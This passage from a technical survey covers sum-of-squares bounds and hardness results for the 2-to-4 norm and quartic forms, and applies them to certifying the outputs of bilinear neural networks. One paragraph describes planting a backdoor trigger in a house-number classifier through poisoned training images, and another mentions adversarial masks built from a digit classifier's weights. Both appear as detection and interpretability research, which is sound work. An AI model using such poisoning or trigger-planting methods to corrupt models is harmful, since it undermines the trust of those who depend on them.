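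Two large sets of points with bounded fourth moments must have similar means if they differ in only a small fraction of their points. To estimate the mean, it is therefore enough to find a large subset of the corrupted data with bounded fourth moments in every direction. But checking this condition means bounding a 2-to-4 norm. The efficient algorithms search for a subset whose bound has an SoS proof, so their error increases with the gap between the true norm and the best bound with an SoS proof.

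With Hopkins and Tiegel's certificate, the error is about ε^(3/4)d^(1/8). Earlier efficient algorithms achieved the smaller of √ε and ε^(3/4)√d under the same assumptions. The new error is smaller than both when ε is below 1/√d. If d = 10,000 and the adversary changes one point in 10,000, then, ignoring constants, the earlier methods give errors of 0.01 and 0.1, the new one gives about 0.003, and the best possible error is 0.001.

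The gains for other problems depend on how many moments are bounded. In clustering, the data come from k groups, and an algorithm can separate them only if their centres are far enough apart. Earlier algorithms need a distance of about √k. With Hopkins and Tiegel's certificate, the required distance is d^(1/4−1/(2q)) · k^(2/q) when the q-th moments are bounded. This is d^(1/8)√k for q = 4, which is no improvement, and d^(3/16)k^(1/4) for q = 8, which is smaller than √k when k > d^(3/4).

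The certificate also gives an algorithm for estimating a covariance matrix from corrupted data, with a relative error of about d^(1/4)√ε for q = 4. Hopkins and Tiegel know of no earlier algorithm for this problem whose error doesn't depend on how stretched the distribution is. These methods are slow because they solve large semidefinite programs. It is an open question whether they could use the much faster eigenvalue computation instead.

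When applied to small-set expansion, the d^(1/8)-approximation algorithm detects sets with low expansion if their measure is below about d^(−1/2), where d is now the dimension of the graph's top eigenspace. This does not improve on an earlier algorithm by Barak, Kelner and Steurer, which handles sets of measure up to about d^(−1/3) because it also uses properties specific to such eigenspaces.

### Where Tensor-SDP is accurate

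Barak and colleagues prove that Tensor-SDP gives a constant-factor bound for two kinds of matrix. The first is the projector onto polynomials of degree at most k on the Boolean cube. The hypercontractive inequality bounds the fourth power of its 2-to-4 norm, in expectation normalization, by 9^k, and Tensor-SDP certifies the same bound.

The usual inductive proof of the inequality needs a change before it becomes an SoS proof, because it takes square roots of E g⁴ and E h⁴, which are not polynomials in the coefficients. Barak and colleagues avoid this by proving a stronger statement about two functions f and g, of degrees at most j and k:

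E f²g² ≤ 9^((j+k)/2) · E f² · E g².

They separate the last variable by writing f = f₀ + xₙf₁ and g = g₀ + xₙg₁. Expanding the product and averaging over xₙ leaves

E[f₀²g₀² + f₁²g₁² + f₀²g₁² + f₁²g₀² + 4f₀f₁g₀g₁].

Since 2(f₀g₁ − f₁g₀)² is never negative, the last term is at most 2f₀²g₁² + 2f₁²g₀². The four remaining products then have coefficients 1, 1, 3 and 3. In the products with coefficient 3, one of the functions has lower degree, so the inductive bound is smaller by a factor of 3, which cancels the coefficient. Adding the four bounds gives the claim. Every step uses only the fact that squares are nonnegative, so the same argument holds for pseudo-expectations. Setting f = g gives the original inequality.

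This result was surprising because researchers had used the same inequality to construct instances of Unique Games that looked hard. The inequality shows that no labelling satisfies many of the rules, but weaker semidefinite relaxations can't certify this at any constant level. Barak and colleagues show that level 8 of SoS certifies that at most one percent of the rules can be satisfied.

The other kind is a random matrix with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, such as random signs, and m rows, where m is at least about d² log d. For a typical unit input, the quartic value averaged over the rows is close to 3. Tensor-SDP proves that it is not much larger for any unit input. When m exceeds d², its bound is at most max(μ₄, 3) plus a constant times d/√m, where μ₄ is the average fourth power of an entry.

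Gaussian rows show why this works when the plain eigenvalue bound fails. The average of (a⊗a)(a⊗a)ᵀ over Gaussian vectors a is a sum of three matrices that all represent the quartic form ‖x‖₂⁴. Two of them have top eigenvalue 1. The third is ggᵀ with g = Σᵢ eᵢ⊗eᵢ, and its top eigenvalue is d. The SoS relaxation allows this matrix to be replaced by the identity, which represents the same form, and this reduces the bound from d + 2 to 3. The rest of the proof shows that a finite sample of rows is close enough to the average.

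If A has m rows and m is far smaller than d², no constant bound is possible, because an input along one of the rows already makes the average about d²/m. With d = 1,000 and m = 10,000, the average is about 100.

### Time exp(√m), and the size of reductions

Barak and colleagues have a simple algorithm for the weaker (c, C) guarantee, which requires deciding only whether the norm is small or large compared with the smallest nonzero singular value. Let A be the projector onto a D-dimensional subspace V of ℝᵐ. In expectation normalization, the task is to decide whether the 2-to-4 norm of A is at most c or at least C. The algorithm uses the fact that a subspace of large dimension always contains a spiky vector.

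To see this, note that the diagonal entries of the projector add up to D, so one of them is at least D/m. Suppose this is the i-th entry, and let u be the i-th column. Then uᵢ is this diagonal entry, and it is also the square of the Euclidean length of u. After scaling to Euclidean length one, u has an entry of at least √(D/m), so the fourth powers of its entries add up to at least D²/m². Converting to expectation norms gives

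‖u‖₄/‖u‖₂ ≥ √D/m^(1/4).

If D is larger than C²√m, this ratio exceeds C, so the norm must be large. With C = 3 and a million rows, this covers every subspace of dimension above 9,000. Otherwise, the algorithm searches a fine grid on the unit sphere of V, which takes time roughly exp(√m) because D is at most C²√m. For the 2-to-q norm, the same method takes time exp(m^(2/q)).

The algorithm's running time limits how compact an NP-hardness reduction can be. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turned 3-SAT formulas of size s into instances of this gap problem for projectors with s^b rows. The algorithm would then solve 3-SAT in time about exp(s^(b/2)). If b were below 2, this would contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of Stearns and Hunt, which is weaker than ETH and remains open after ETH's refutation. Under SH, the projector must therefore have at least s^(2−o(1)) rows, which rules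 out a reduction of nearly linear size like Dinur's for 3-SAT. For the 2-to-q norm, the corresponding lower bound is s^(q/2−o(1)) rows.

The consequences for small-set expansion are stronger. Barak and colleagues combine the algorithm for large q with their theorem on graphs to get an algorithm that runs in time exp(N^(O(1/log(1/ν)))) on graphs with N vertices. For any ν below 0.4 and small enough δ, it distinguishes graphs in which all sets of measure at most δ have expansion at least 1 − ν from graphs in which some set of measure at most δ² has expansion at most 1/2. As ν shrinks, the exponent of N tends to zero. Under Stearns and Hunt's hypothesis, an NP-hardness proof for this problem would therefore need graphs whose size is a power of s, with an exponent that grows at least in proportion to log(1/ν). Arora, Barak and Steurer had earlier found an algorithm with similar performance, also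 by showing that a graph whose top eigenspace is too large can't be a small-set expander.

The only known algorithm for approximating the 2-to-4 norm of a general matrix within a constant factor searches the whole unit sphere in d dimensions and takes time exp(O(d)). The reduction from 3-SAT rules out only running times of the form m^(log^δ m) with δ < 1.

### Additive error

Allowing additive error makes the problem much easier. Barak and colleagues prove that SoS at level O(log m/ε²) estimates ‖A‖₂→₄⁴ to within ε times the Hölder bound σ²R², where σ is the largest singular value and R is the length of the longest row. The running time is exp(O(log² m/ε²)). Brandão and Harrow later used a different method to reduce it to m^(O(1/ε²)), which is polynomial for any fixed ε.

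The proof treats the quartic value as the acceptance probability of a quantum measurement on two unentangled states x and y. The first party measures x and obtains outcome i with probability ⟨aᵢ,x⟩²/σ². These probabilities add up to at most 1, because Σᵢ⟨aᵢ,x⟩² ≤ σ². The second party learns i, measures y, and accepts with probability ⟨aᵢ,y⟩²/R², which is also at most 1. The total probability of acceptance is

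Σᵢ ⟨aᵢ,x⟩²⟨aᵢ,y⟩²/(σ²R²),

and for x = y this is ‖Ax‖₄⁴ divided by the Hölder bound. Brandão, Christandl and Yard had shown that entanglement is of little use against measurements of this kind, in which the parties measure separately and send one classical message. Their theorem implies that a level of order log m/ε² is enough for error ε.

Even for random matrices, the Hölder bound can be far too large for this guarantee to help. With d² rows and independent Gaussian entries, σ² is of order d² and R² is of order d, so the Hölder bound is of order d³, while T is of order d². Reducing the error to a constant multiple of T would require ε to be of order 1/d, for which the theorem requires a level above d². With slightly more rows, the basic level of Tensor-SDP is already accurate, so the theorem greatly overestimates the level needed for such matrices.

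It also does not help with the projectors that come from small-set expansion, because the question there is whether the norm stays below a constant, and the Hölder bound for a subspace of dimension D is at least D in expectation normalization.

### General quartic forms

For an arbitrary quartic form p, an eigenvalue bound again approximates the maximum of |p(x)| on the sphere within a factor of d, where d is now the number of variables. Let T be the symmetric tensor of p. Its entries form a d² × d² matrix of d × d blocks, where block (i,j) represents the bilinear form T(eᵢ, y, eⱼ, z). The top singular value of each block is at most the injective norm of T, which equals the maximum of |p| on the sphere by Banach's theorem. Each row has d blocks, so the top singular value of the whole matrix is at most d times this maximum.

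Bhattiprolu and colleagues improve the factor by allowing more time. For any level ℓ up to d, their algorithm runs in time d^O(ℓ) and approximates the quartic value within the following factors, up to constants. The last column is for constant ℓ and d = 10,000.

| Quartic form | Factor in time d^O(ℓ) | Polynomial time, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary coefficients | d/ℓ | 10,000 |
| Nonnegative coefficients | √(d/ℓ) | 100 |
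| At most t nonzero terms | √(t/ℓ) | about 316 for t = 100,000 |

The bound for sparse forms is better than the general one when t is below d²/ℓ. In each case the algorithm also returns an input at which |p| is within the stated factor of its maximum. It finds this input by computing top eigenvectors of d^O(ℓ) matrices of size d × d, without solving a semidefinite program. The SoS relaxation appears only in the analysis, which shows that the relaxation's bound at level ℓ is within the same factor of the maximum.

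The bound improves with ℓ because the algorithm replaces p with p^(ℓ/4), which has degree ℓ and many more matrix representations. A product of ℓ different variables appears in ℓ! places in the matrix, and spreading its coefficient evenly over these places lowers the top eigenvalue. A pure power such as x₁^ℓ appears in only one place, so its coefficient can't be spread. The analysis therefore has to reduce the problem to polynomials in which no variable is repeated.

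The standard way to do this gives each of the ℓ factors in a product its own copy of the variables, which increases the number of variables from d to dℓ and cancels the gain. Bhattiprolu and colleagues prove a weaker separation that needs only 2d variables. They also treat a quartic form as a quadratic form whose coefficients are quadratic forms. Eigenvalue methods solve the inner quadratic problems exactly, which reduces the approximation factor from d²/ℓ² to d/ℓ.

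At constant ℓ, the general factor of d doesn't improve on earlier work. A 2010 polynomial-time algorithm by He and colleagues already achieved it, and So reduced the factor to d/log d by estimating the diameters of convex bodies. Because So's approach doesn't use the polynomial's structure, it doesn't give the better factors for nonnegative or sparse forms. In 2025, *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* listed the same three trade-offs.

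The result of Bhattiprolu and colleagues also gave the best factor known at the time for the 2-to-4 norm of very tall matrices, although it does not use the special form Σᵢ⟨aᵢ,x⟩⁴. Their trade-off requires ℓ = √d to reach a factor of √d for the quartic value, and so takes time exp(O(√d · log d)). Hopkins and Tiegel reach the same factor in polynomial time, but only for the 2-to-4 norm. Their argument depends on the four vectors in each term aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ being identical, and they leave open whether it extends to the best separable state problem, where the two vectors in a product state x⊗y may differ.

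## Proved failures of sum-of-squares, and average-case evidence

A single bad input is enough to show that a particular algorithm fails. For a relaxation, such an input is called an integrality gap, meaning an instance on which the relaxation's bound is far above the true maximum. Tall Gaussian matrices, for example, are integrality gaps for the eigenvalue bound. Proofs of this kind need no hypothesis about 3-SAT or small-set expansion, so they hold even if ETH is false, but they apply to only one family of algorithms. *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* gives the usual reason for studying these families, which is that linear and semidefinite hierarchies capture most known efficient algorithms for optimization problems, with some exceptions.

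The SoS bound at level ℓ is the largest value of Ẽ[p] over all pseudo-expectations Ẽ of degree ℓ, which are linear functionals that behave like averages over points on the sphere. Proving an integrality gap therefore requires showing that p is small at every point of the sphere and constructing a pseudo-expectation under which p is large.

### A gap for the 2-to-4 norm at about log d levels

Harrow, Natarajan and Wu (2016), in *Limitations of semidefinite programs for separable states and entangled games*, proved that SoS needs at least log d/poly(log log d) levels to approximate the 2-to-4 norm of d-dimensional matrices within any constant factor. Level ℓ takes time d^O(ℓ), so this many levels take time roughly d^(log d). Nobody had previously found a gap for this norm at any number of levels that grows with d, and Barak had posed finding one as an open problem.

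Their starting point is a system of equations on which SoS fails. The system has n variables with values ±1 and equations of the form xᵢxⱼxₖ = 1 or xᵢxⱼxₖ = −1, with the triples and right-hand sides chosen at random. With about n/ε² equations, no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 1/2 + ε of them. Grigoriev nevertheless constructed a pseudo-expectation of degree proportional to n that satisfies all of them.

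The construction defines Ẽ from what one can derive by multiplying equations. For example, multiplying x₁x₂x₃ = 1 and x₃x₄x₅ = −1 gives x₁x₂x₄x₅ = −1, because x₃² = 1. If a derivation that uses only short products forces the value of some product, Ẽ gives the product that value, and otherwise Ẽ gives it 0. The equations contradict each other, but every derivation of the contradiction involves a product of a constant fraction of all the variables, so the values are consistent below that degree.

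### Carrying a false solution through a reduction

A reduction from problem A to problem B usually comes with a map φ that turns each solution x of an A-instance into a solution φ(x) of the corresponding B-instance. Suppose that every coordinate of φ(x) is a polynomial in x of degree at most k. Given a pseudo-expectation Ẽ_A of degree ℓ, define

Ẽ_B[f] = Ẽ_A[f(φ(x))].

If f has degree at most ℓ/(2k), then f(φ(x)) has degree at most ℓ/2, so Ẽ_B[f²] is nonnegative. Ẽ_B is therefore a pseudo-expectation of degree ℓ/k for problem B. The ordinary correctness proof of the reduction shows that the true value of the B-instance is small, so the gap also holds for B, at a level lower by a factor of k.

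Harrow and colleagues apply this to the chain of reductions that leads from 3-SAT through unentangled quantum proofs to the 2-to-4 norm. The original chain begins with the PCP theorem, whose map has too high a degree. The random equations already have a constant gap, so a simpler translation into 2-out-of-4 clauses is enough. For each equation xᵢxⱼxₖ = 1, they introduce new variables y₁, y₂, y₃ and require exactly two values of +1 in each of

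(xᵢ, y₂, y₃, z), (xⱼ, y₁, y₃, z), (xₖ, y₁, y₂, z),

where z is a variable shared by all the clauses and can be taken to equal 1. The four entries of a satisfied clause multiply to 1. Since each y appears twice, the product of all twelve entries is xᵢxⱼxₖ, so if this is −1, at least one clause fails. If it is 1, suitable values exist. For example, when all three x's are 1, setting every y to −1 satisfies the clauses. Each y depends on only three x's, so this map has degree at most 3.

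The expensive step is the one to quantum proofs. An honest proof consists of √n · poly log n copies of a short state with amplitudes ±1/√n, so the amplitudes of the whole proof are products of that many variables. Averaging the honest proofs with Ẽ gives a genuine quantum state, because the positivity of Ẽ ensures that the resulting matrix has no negative eigenvalues. This state passes every test with certainty. One test, for example, rejects when two copies give opposite signs for the same pair of variables. The probability of this is proportional to the pseudo-expectation of a polynomial with the factor

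(xᵢ + xⱼ)²(xᵢ − xⱼ)² = (xᵢ² − xⱼ²)²,

which vanishes because xᵢ² = xⱼ² = 1. Yet the equations have no good assignment, so no unentangled proof passes with more than a small constant probability. The averaged state must be entangled, and SoS at this level can't detect that.

The final step to the 2-to-4 norm has constant degree. Dividing the initial degree, which is proportional to n, by √n · poly log n leaves about √n levels. Since the dimension d satisfies log d = √n · poly log n, the number of levels is log d up to powers of log log d.

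### What the level means

The d^(log d) running time roughly matches the lower bound that the 3-SAT reduction gave under ETH. That reduction also implied that SoS gaps exist at these levels, but it relied on ETH and did not produce a gap. The direct proof produces one without assuming ETH.

The level is also close to the O(log m/ε²) levels of the known additive algorithm. But that algorithm's error is relative to the Hölder bound, and Harrow and colleagues don't show that the Hölder bound is close to the true value for their matrices. SoS might therefore need many more than log d levels for a constant factor. The SoS bound is known to come close to the maximum once the level is proportional to the dimension, which is no better than searching the whole sphere.

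The lower bound is much stronger for nearly exact answers. On the separable-state problem, the quantum counterpart of the 2-to-4 norm, SoS needs about d levels, up to logarithmic factors, and hence exponential time, to reduce the error to about 1/d. Harrow and colleagues also show that semidefinite programs outside the SoS family need size d^(log d/poly(log log d)) to reach an error of 1/poly(d), provided that the feasible region doesn't depend on the input matrix. Their proof uses a technique of Lee, Raghavendra and Steurer and doesn't give this bound for constant error.

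The gap has a weakness as evidence about other algorithms. Written with bits instead of signs, the initial equations are linear equations modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination finds the contradiction in polynomial time. An algorithm that could recover the equations from the matrix could therefore certify that the norm is small, even though SoS doesn't. This weakness is limited, because elimination stops working once a small fraction of the equations in a satisfiable system is wrong. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies 99 percent of the equations from systems where none satisfies more than 51 percent.

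Like the 3-SAT reduction, the result implies nothing about small-set expansion. As of 2016, Harrow and colleagues knew of no SoS gap for that problem at a growing number of levels.

### Polynomial gaps for other quartic forms

For quartic forms that don't come from a 2-to-4 norm, the SoS bound can be wrong by a factor that is a power of the number of variables. The simplest example is a form in n variables with independent random coefficients ±1. Its value at any fixed unit vector is typically at most about 1 in size, but its maximum over the sphere is about √n, because the sphere contains exponentially many essentially different directions. The level-4 SoS bound grows like n, as does the top eigenvalue of a random n² × n² matrix of signs. With 10,000 variables, and ignoring constants, the true maximum is about 100 and the bound is about 10,000.

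For random quartic forms, raising the sum-of-squares level improves the bound only slowly, as two results cited by Bhattiprolu and colleagues show. Level ℓ certifies a bound within a factor of about √(n/ℓ) of the true maximum, up to logarithmic factors, and the gap is at least about √(n/ℓ^O(1)) when ℓ is at least a small power of n. Even some relaxations that take time exp(n^ε), for a small constant ε, are therefore off by a factor that is a power of n.

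This gap shrinks to a constant factor when c‖x‖₂⁴ is added to the random form p to turn it into a 2-to-4 norm. The shifted form must be a sum of fourth powers, and therefore a sum of squares, so c must be at least the SoS bound for −p, which is also about n. The shifted form has a true maximum of at least c and an SoS bound of about c + n, so the ratio is at most about 2. Random forms therefore give a large SoS gap for general quartics but not for the 2-to-4 norm.

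Bhattiprolu and colleagues show that SoS can fail even without the cancellation caused by random signs, on forms whose coefficients are all nonnegative. They take a random graph in which each pair of n vertices has an edge with probability n^(−1/3), and add up the products xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ over all sets of four vertices that are joined to one another. There are about n²/24 such sets, so the form is about 1/24 at the flat vector, whose entries are all 1/√n. The form's maximum on the sphere is at most a power of log n, but the level-4 SoS bound is at least n^(1/6), up to logarithmic factors.

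The false solution comes from the n² × n² matrix M that has a 1 wherever two pairs of vertices together make up one of these sets. Its most negative eigenvalue is about −n^(1/6). Adding n^(1/6) to the diagonal entries for the roughly n^(5/3) pairs joined by an edge, along with some smaller corrections, removes the negative eigenvalues and gives a valid pseudo-expectation after rescaling. The form's value under it is, up to constants, the number of ones in M divided by the sum of the new diagonal entries:

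n²/(n^(5/3) · n^(1/6)) = n^(1/6).

For a million variables this is 10. The best guarantee for nonnegative coefficients at constant level is a factor of √n, or 1,000, so the true worst case is between 10 and 1,000.

At higher levels, Bhattiprolu and colleagues prove a similar gap only for a weaker relaxation. Like SoS, this relaxation minimizes over the matrices that represent a power of the form, but it uses the largest absolute eigenvalue instead of the largest eigenvalue. At level ℓ the gap is n^(1/6)/(ℓ log n)^O(1). Their method for lifting the level-4 solution would work for SoS itself if two rearrangements of the solution matrix also had no negative eigenvalues.

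### Hard to detect, easy to estimate

Average-case arguments can apply to more than one family of algorithms. *From Reverse Detection–Estimation Gaps to Computational Lower Bounds for Norm Approximation* (Tang, Han and Zhang, 2026) starts from statistical problems in which a signal is hard to detect but easy to estimate. A good estimate can fail to reveal whether there is a signal when nobody knows how to compute the estimate's size.

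Their planted-clique example uses a random graph on p vertices in which each pair is joined with probability 1/2, and someone may then have chosen k vertices and joined all of them to one another. When k is well below √p, no known polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell whether this has happened. Subtracting 1/2 from each off-diagonal entry of the adjacency matrix gives a matrix M, whose k-sparse spectral norm is the largest |uᵀMu| over unit vectors u with at most k nonzero entries. A planted clique contributes (k−1)/2 to this norm, while the random edges contribute only a constant times √(k log(ep/k)). For p = 1,000,000 and k = 500, these are about 250 and a constant times 66. M is thus a good estimate of the signal, and anyone who could compute its norm could detect large enough cliques.

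A rough approximation of the norm is also enough to detect the signal. Let s be the size of the signal and r the error of the estimate, both measured in this norm. Suppose an algorithm computes an upper bound on the estimate's norm that is too large by a factor of at most γ, where γ < s/(4r). Without a signal, the estimate has norm at most r, so the bound is at most γr < s/4. With a signal, the estimate has norm at least s − r, so the bound is above 3s/4. Comparing the bound with s/2 therefore detects the signal. If detection is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the norm within a factor below s/(4r).

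Tang and colleagues treat quartic forms using data in p dimensions. The data are standard Gaussian when there is no signal, and a signal makes them slightly non-Gaussian along a hidden direction without changing their covariance. The fourth cumulant, a tensor built from fourth and lower moments, is zero for Gaussian data, so it isolates the signal's effect. With about p³/2 data points, the sample cumulant has an error of order 1/p in the injective norm, while the signal is of order 1/√p, up to logarithmic factors. The ratio of signal to error is √p/(log p)^18.

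The table gives the resulting lower bounds for tensors of order four, up to constants. For tensors of order r, the exponent of p is r/4 − 1/2 in the approximation factors these bounds rule out and r/2 − 1 in the best known approximation factors.

| Norm | Excluded factor | Best known factor | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injective norm (quartic forms) | √p/(log p)^18 | p/log p | Low-degree conjecture for the cumulant model |
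| Nuclear norm | √p/(log p)^18 | p/log p | The same |
| Tensor cut norm | √p/(log p)^B, for any B > 1 | p | Low-degree conjecture for spiked tensors |
| k-sparse spectral norm of a matrix | √(k/log(ep/k)) | √k | Planted clique |
| Normalized k-sparse cut norm of a matrix | √(k/log(ep/k)) | √k | Planted clique |

The nuclear norm is the dual of the injective norm. Its lower bound applies only to approximations that are themselves norms and whose duals are easy to compute. The cut norms measure the largest sum of entries in a block, up to normalization.

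For quartic forms, this argument rules out far larger approximation factors than the reductions from 3-SAT and small-set expansion, which only rule out factors smaller than any fixed power of the dimension. The exponent 1/2 also matches the SoS gap for random forms and the best algorithm for nonnegative coefficients. However, the logarithmic factor makes the bound purely asymptotic, since √p exceeds (log p)^18 only when p is above about 10^82, ignoring constants.

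The lower bound doesn't carry over to the 2-to-4 norm. The average fourth power of the data along a unit vector is a quartic form of the kind that defines the 2-to-4 norm, but it is close to 3 in every direction, and the hidden signal changes it by only about 1/√p. An algorithm that approximates the norm within a constant factor, or even within one percent, would therefore miss the signal. Subtracting the 3 gives the cumulant, which makes the signal visible but is no longer in the 2-to-4 class.

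### The low-degree conjecture

Tang and colleagues prove that no low-degree polynomial in the data can detect the signal reliably. They compare each polynomial's average when there is a signal with its typical size when there is none, and show that the ratio stays bounded as p grows, for all degrees up to a constant times log² p. Polynomial-time algorithms are conjectured to do no better in this model.

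In many statistical problems, low-degree polynomials succeed exactly where the best known efficient algorithms do, but the general conjecture based on this pattern is false in its broad forms. Holmgren and Wein gave counterexamples in 2020, and papers from 2025 and 2026 refuted versions about quasipolynomial-time and polynomial-time algorithms. Tang and colleagues therefore state the conjecture separately for each model. An efficient detection algorithm for the cumulant model would remove the lower bound for quartic forms but not the one for sparse matrices, which depends on the hardness of planted clique.

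### Gaps that stronger relaxations closed

Failures of weak relaxations have been misleading before. In the best-known case, semidefinite relaxations weaker than SoS failed on certain Unique Games instances at every constant level, but Barak and colleagues later solved those instances with level 8 of SoS.

Something similar happened with entangled states, where one of the weaker tests checks only whether a state extends consistently to many exchangeable copies. The antisymmetric state, which changes sign when its two particles trade places, is entangled but passes this test until the number of copies exceeds the dimension. The SoS relaxation includes a simple condition, positive partial transpose, that detects the entanglement at once. Harrow and colleagues report that the full relaxation eliminates nearly all earlier gaps of this type. It could also eliminate the higher-level gap for nonnegative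 quartics, since that gap too concerns a relaxation weaker than SoS.

The gaps for SoS itself are different. For the random equations, the random forms and the random graph, a counting argument over the random choices shows that the true value is small, and no low-degree SoS proof can replace that argument. Barak has suggested as a rule of thumb that SoS can reproduce most other arguments. Harrow and colleagues found exceptions for a related hierarchy, in quantum games where the upper bounds on the values are proved without random choices or low-degree polynomials.

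The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture makes semidefinite gaps stronger evidence of hardness than they were in 2012, at least for some problems. As Aaronson explains, the conjecture implies that many optimization problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than semidefinite relaxations do. For constraint satisfaction problems such as Max-Cut, a gap for a basic relaxation therefore limits every polynomial-time algorithm, assuming P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved a theorem of this kind for quartic forms on the sphere.

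## What the results say about bounding a quartic network

Interpretability researchers train models whose outputs are explicit polynomials in the inputs, and some hope to prove bounds on those outputs from the weights alone. The squaring network whose largest output is ‖A‖₂→₄⁴ is one of the simplest such models. The hardness results limit how well any one fast method can bound the outputs of all such models, but they imply much less about any particular model.

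### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer applies two matrices to its input, multiplies the results entry by entry and mixes the products with a third matrix P:

x ↦ P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)).

Each output is a quadratic form in x, and a second bilinear layer multiplies these forms together to produce quartic forms. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) gives evidence that trained models use this kind of composition. Ten-layer bilinear transformers learned cubic functions from examples in their input, and they did significantly worse when each layer could multiply only the original inputs, not products from earlier layers. According to *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025), a network with L weight matrices and an activation of degree K computes a homogeneous polynomial of degree K^(L−1). With K = 2 and L = 3, the degree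 is four.

Bilinear layers closely resemble the SwiGLU layers common in current language models, which pass one of the two products through the function swish(t) = t/(1+e^(−t)) before multiplying. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers reach the same loss as SwiGLU for equal training time and a slightly higher loss for equal data. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, also replaced the softmax in attention with a product of two linear attention patterns. At about 500 million parameters, a model with bilinear layers and this attention needed about 4 percent more batches of data to reach the same loss. Allowing for differences in speed and parameter count, Riggs estimates that this attention is between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better than the standard kind. However, *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic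 Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers perform worse and use data less efficiently than SwiGLU in some settings.

These layers are attractive because their weights describe their behaviour on every input. Most interpretability methods study a model's activations on a dataset, which may reveal little about other kinds of input. Pearce and colleagues used only the weights of a digit classifier to construct masks that, when added to images, make the classifier misread them. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) adds that composing polynomials gives another polynomial, so the same algebra applies to a stack of layers.

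### Inputs on a sphere

Language models usually normalize the input to each layer. Riggs's models use RMS normalization, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The resulting input z has d entries and satisfies Σ z_k² = d, so it lies on a sphere of radius √d, apart from a tiny correction that prevents division by zero. One can absorb any learned scale factors into W and V.

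Moving from the unit sphere to the sphere of radius √d multiplies the values of a quartic form by d², which is about 16.8 million for d = 4,096, but does not change the ratio between a computed bound and the true maximum. The inputs a model encounters in practice may cover only part of the sphere, so a bound for the whole sphere is valid for them but may be too large.

If the model also normalizes between two bilinear layers, the result is no longer a polynomial. The second layer's input then also has length √d, so its output in any fixed direction is at most d times the largest eigenvalue of the corresponding matrix. This simple bound can be loose when the first layer can't produce a vector close to the top eigenvector. The quartic problem arises when there is no normalization between the two layers, or when bounding the length of a single layer's output.

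### What one layer's weights prove

Pearce and colleagues suggest that measuring the weights an explanation leaves out could let one "plausibly prove bounds on a layer's outputs". This works exactly for a single output direction, because a quadratic form on the unit sphere lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of its matrix. If an explanation keeps only the top few eigenvectors, its error is at most the largest absolute value among the discarded eigenvalues. They studied a direction in a small language model that becomes active on phrases such as "not good". Its two outlying eigenvalues are −0.66 and 0.62, so the quadratic form lies between these numbers for every unit input.

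Combining such bounds over many directions can give a very loose result. A squaring unit with weights aᵢ outputs at most ‖aᵢ‖₂², so the squared length of the layer's output is at most Σᵢ‖aᵢ‖₂⁴. This bound would be exact if one input could maximize every unit at once. For the identity matrix with 4,096 rows, the sum is 4,096, but the maximum is 1.

Averages are often easier to compute than maxima. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare two polynomial networks by the cosine of the angle between them as functions, averaged over Gaussian inputs. They can compute this cosine layer by layer from the weights, without sampling inputs or writing out the full polynomial, because averages of products of Gaussian variables have closed formulas.

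They tested the measure on a classifier of house numbers. During training they stamped a small black diamond on 10 percent of the images and labelled those images as 9s. The trigger then worked 96 percent of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 percent. They grouped the models into those from before the attack and those from after it, and scored each measure as the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the groups. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a difference of only 0.09. The weight-based measure gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for the digit 9. This shows that weights can reveal a change that doesn't show up on ordinary test data, but an average over all inputs doesn't bound the largest output.

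### The certification argument

Let T be the largest value of ‖Ax‖₄⁴ on the unit sphere. Suppose that a method takes any matrix A, runs in time polynomial in its size and returns a number B with

T ≤ B ≤ κT

for some fixed κ.

Such a method would solve 3-SAT too quickly. With k copies, Barak and colleagues' reduction turns a satisfiable formula into a matrix with T = 1 and an unsatisfiable one into a matrix with T ≤ (3/4)^k. For κ = 100, choosing k = 17 makes (3/4)^k about 0.0075, so B is at least 1 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.76 for an unsatisfiable one. Rounding the matrix entries to a suitable number of digits doesn't close this gap.

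For a formula with n variables, the whole procedure takes time 2^(√n · poly log n), which the unproven Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) rules out. So under SH, no polynomial-time method gives a valid upper bound within a constant factor for every weight matrix, no matter how large the constant is. For randomized methods that may err, the same conclusion follows from the randomized version of SH that Brunner and colleagues define.

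The argument rules out only a method that is fast, valid and accurate to within a constant factor on every matrix. The eigenvalue bound is not accurate enough, and an exhaustive search of the sphere is too slow. A fast method may still be accurate on many matrices and give a poor bound, or none, on the others.

The same reasoning applies to searching for a bad input. If a fast method always found an input with output at least T/κ, multiplying that output by κ would give a valid upper bound within a factor of κ. Under SH, neither certification nor search can achieve a constant factor on every network in polynomial time. This also holds for the maximum length √T of a single squaring layer's output, because squaring a constant-factor approximation of √T gives a constant-factor approximation of T.

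### Signed weights, biases and extra layers

A method that handles a larger class of networks must also handle the squaring networks within it. Two-layer bilinear networks are one such class, since they compute ‖Ax‖₄⁴ when the first layer has W = V = A, the second has W = V = I, and the output is the sum of the second layer's entries.

Allowing negative output weights lets terms cancel, but it doesn't make bounding easier, because the class still includes the networks with all output weights equal to 1. Signed weights produce every quartic form, and for general quartic forms Tang and colleagues' conditional result rules out far larger approximation factors than the 3-SAT reduction does. Allowing biases doesn't make bounding easier either, since a method that allows them must also work when they are all zero.

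Adding a third layer that squares the output changes its maximum from T to T². A bound within a factor of κ for the deeper network would give a bound within √κ for the original one. Each further squaring layer replaces that factor with its square root, so a constant-factor bound for deeper networks would imply a tighter one for two-layer networks.

The argument also covers SwiGLU. Swish satisfies swish(t) − swish(−t) = t, so for any numbers l and r,

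swish(l) · r + swish(−l) · (−r) = lr.

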